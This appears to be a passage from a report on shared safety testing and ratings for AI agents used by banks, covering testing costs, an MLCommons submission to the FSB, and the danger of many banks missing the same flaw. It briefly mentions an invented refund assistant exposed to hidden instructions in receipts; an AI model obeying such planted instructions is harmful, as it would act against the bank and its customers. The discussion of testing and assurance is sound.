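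Duplicated testing is the easier cost to reduce. Suppose 200 banks use the same model and each spends £60,000 testing it, for a total of £12 million. If they together paid £500,000 for a shared test of the common hazards, and each then spent £25,000 testing its own configuration, the total would fall to £5.5 million. Smaller banks would probably gain most, because many of them couldn't afford to test for the common hazards on their own.

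### The case for a shared rating

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate grades, calls for standard measures for AI agents in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (8 July 2026). Its Financial Services Working Group includes several banks, and one of its co-chairs is Michael Hsu, a former head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. The group complains that developers cite their own evaluations while each bank builds its own tests, so risk managers and bank examiners have little they can compare. It likens the measures it wants to the capital and liquidity ratios that help people judge a bank's strength.

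MLCommons also argues that uncertainty about how regulators will react is holding many banks back from using agents. This is plausible, but its letter gives no figures to support it. MLCommons also has an interest, since it would be an obvious candidate to write the tests, though a standards body is still more neutral than a developer grading its own model.

The response is strongest on what a rating should claim. A tester would state the setting, the actions the agent may and may not take, and the controls around it, rather than call the agent "safe". The tester would also give the system's version and how long the result is valid. The invented bank could have learned about the risk of hidden instructions from a rating for "an assistant that reads receipts and pays refunds" before it built anything.

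But a test of a narrow claim is harder to share. A test of typed privacy questions is somewhat useful to all 200 banks, while a test of refund assistants might help only 30, and fewer if each uses different tools. If the test cost £500,000, each bank's share would rise from £2,500 to nearly £17,000. Shared tests therefore make most sense for common jobs with similar tools, such as answering questions about accounts. The FSB draft suggests that institutions, authorities and suppliers develop assurance tools for finance together. MLCommons asked the FSB to set up a dedicated workstream, but there is no sign that it has done so.

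### When many banks rely on the same result

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on the same few agencies' ratings of mortgage securities, which proved far too generous. A shared AI safety rating could likewise lead many banks to miss the same risks.

Suppose ten banks are considering a model with a dangerous flaw, and any bank that misses the flaw will deploy it:

| Approach | Chance that a given bank misses the flaw | Average number of banks exposed | Chance that all ten are exposed |
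|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank runs its own tests | 40% | 4 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All ten rely on one specialist rating | 20% | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| All ten use the rating and their own tests | 8% | 0.8 | About 1 in 50,000 |

The specialist is better at finding flaws, so each bank is safer relying on the rating than on its own tests. A supervisor might still prefer separate tests, because ten banks failing together can do more damage than four failing at different times. Banks do best on every measure when they use both the rating and their own tests, but the figures are calculated on the assumption that the tests are independent. If the banks all buy their tests from one company, or use the same scorer as the rating body, they will tend to miss the same flaws.

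The Federal Reserve treats models' reliance on common data or methods as a source of aggregate risk, which a bank should assess alongside the risk of each model. If 15 of a bank's approvals depend on one rating and the rating body finds an error in its scorer, the bank has to reopen all 15. It can do this quickly only if its inventory shows which approvals used the rating.

A popular rating could also push banks towards the same supplier. In its draft, the FSB asks institutions to record their dependence on AI suppliers and to prepare exit plans for important, high-risk uses, with another supplier or manual work as the fallback. A bank can't see how many of its competitors rely on the same model or rating, but a supervisor could find out by asking banks to name the ratings they relied on in their approvals.
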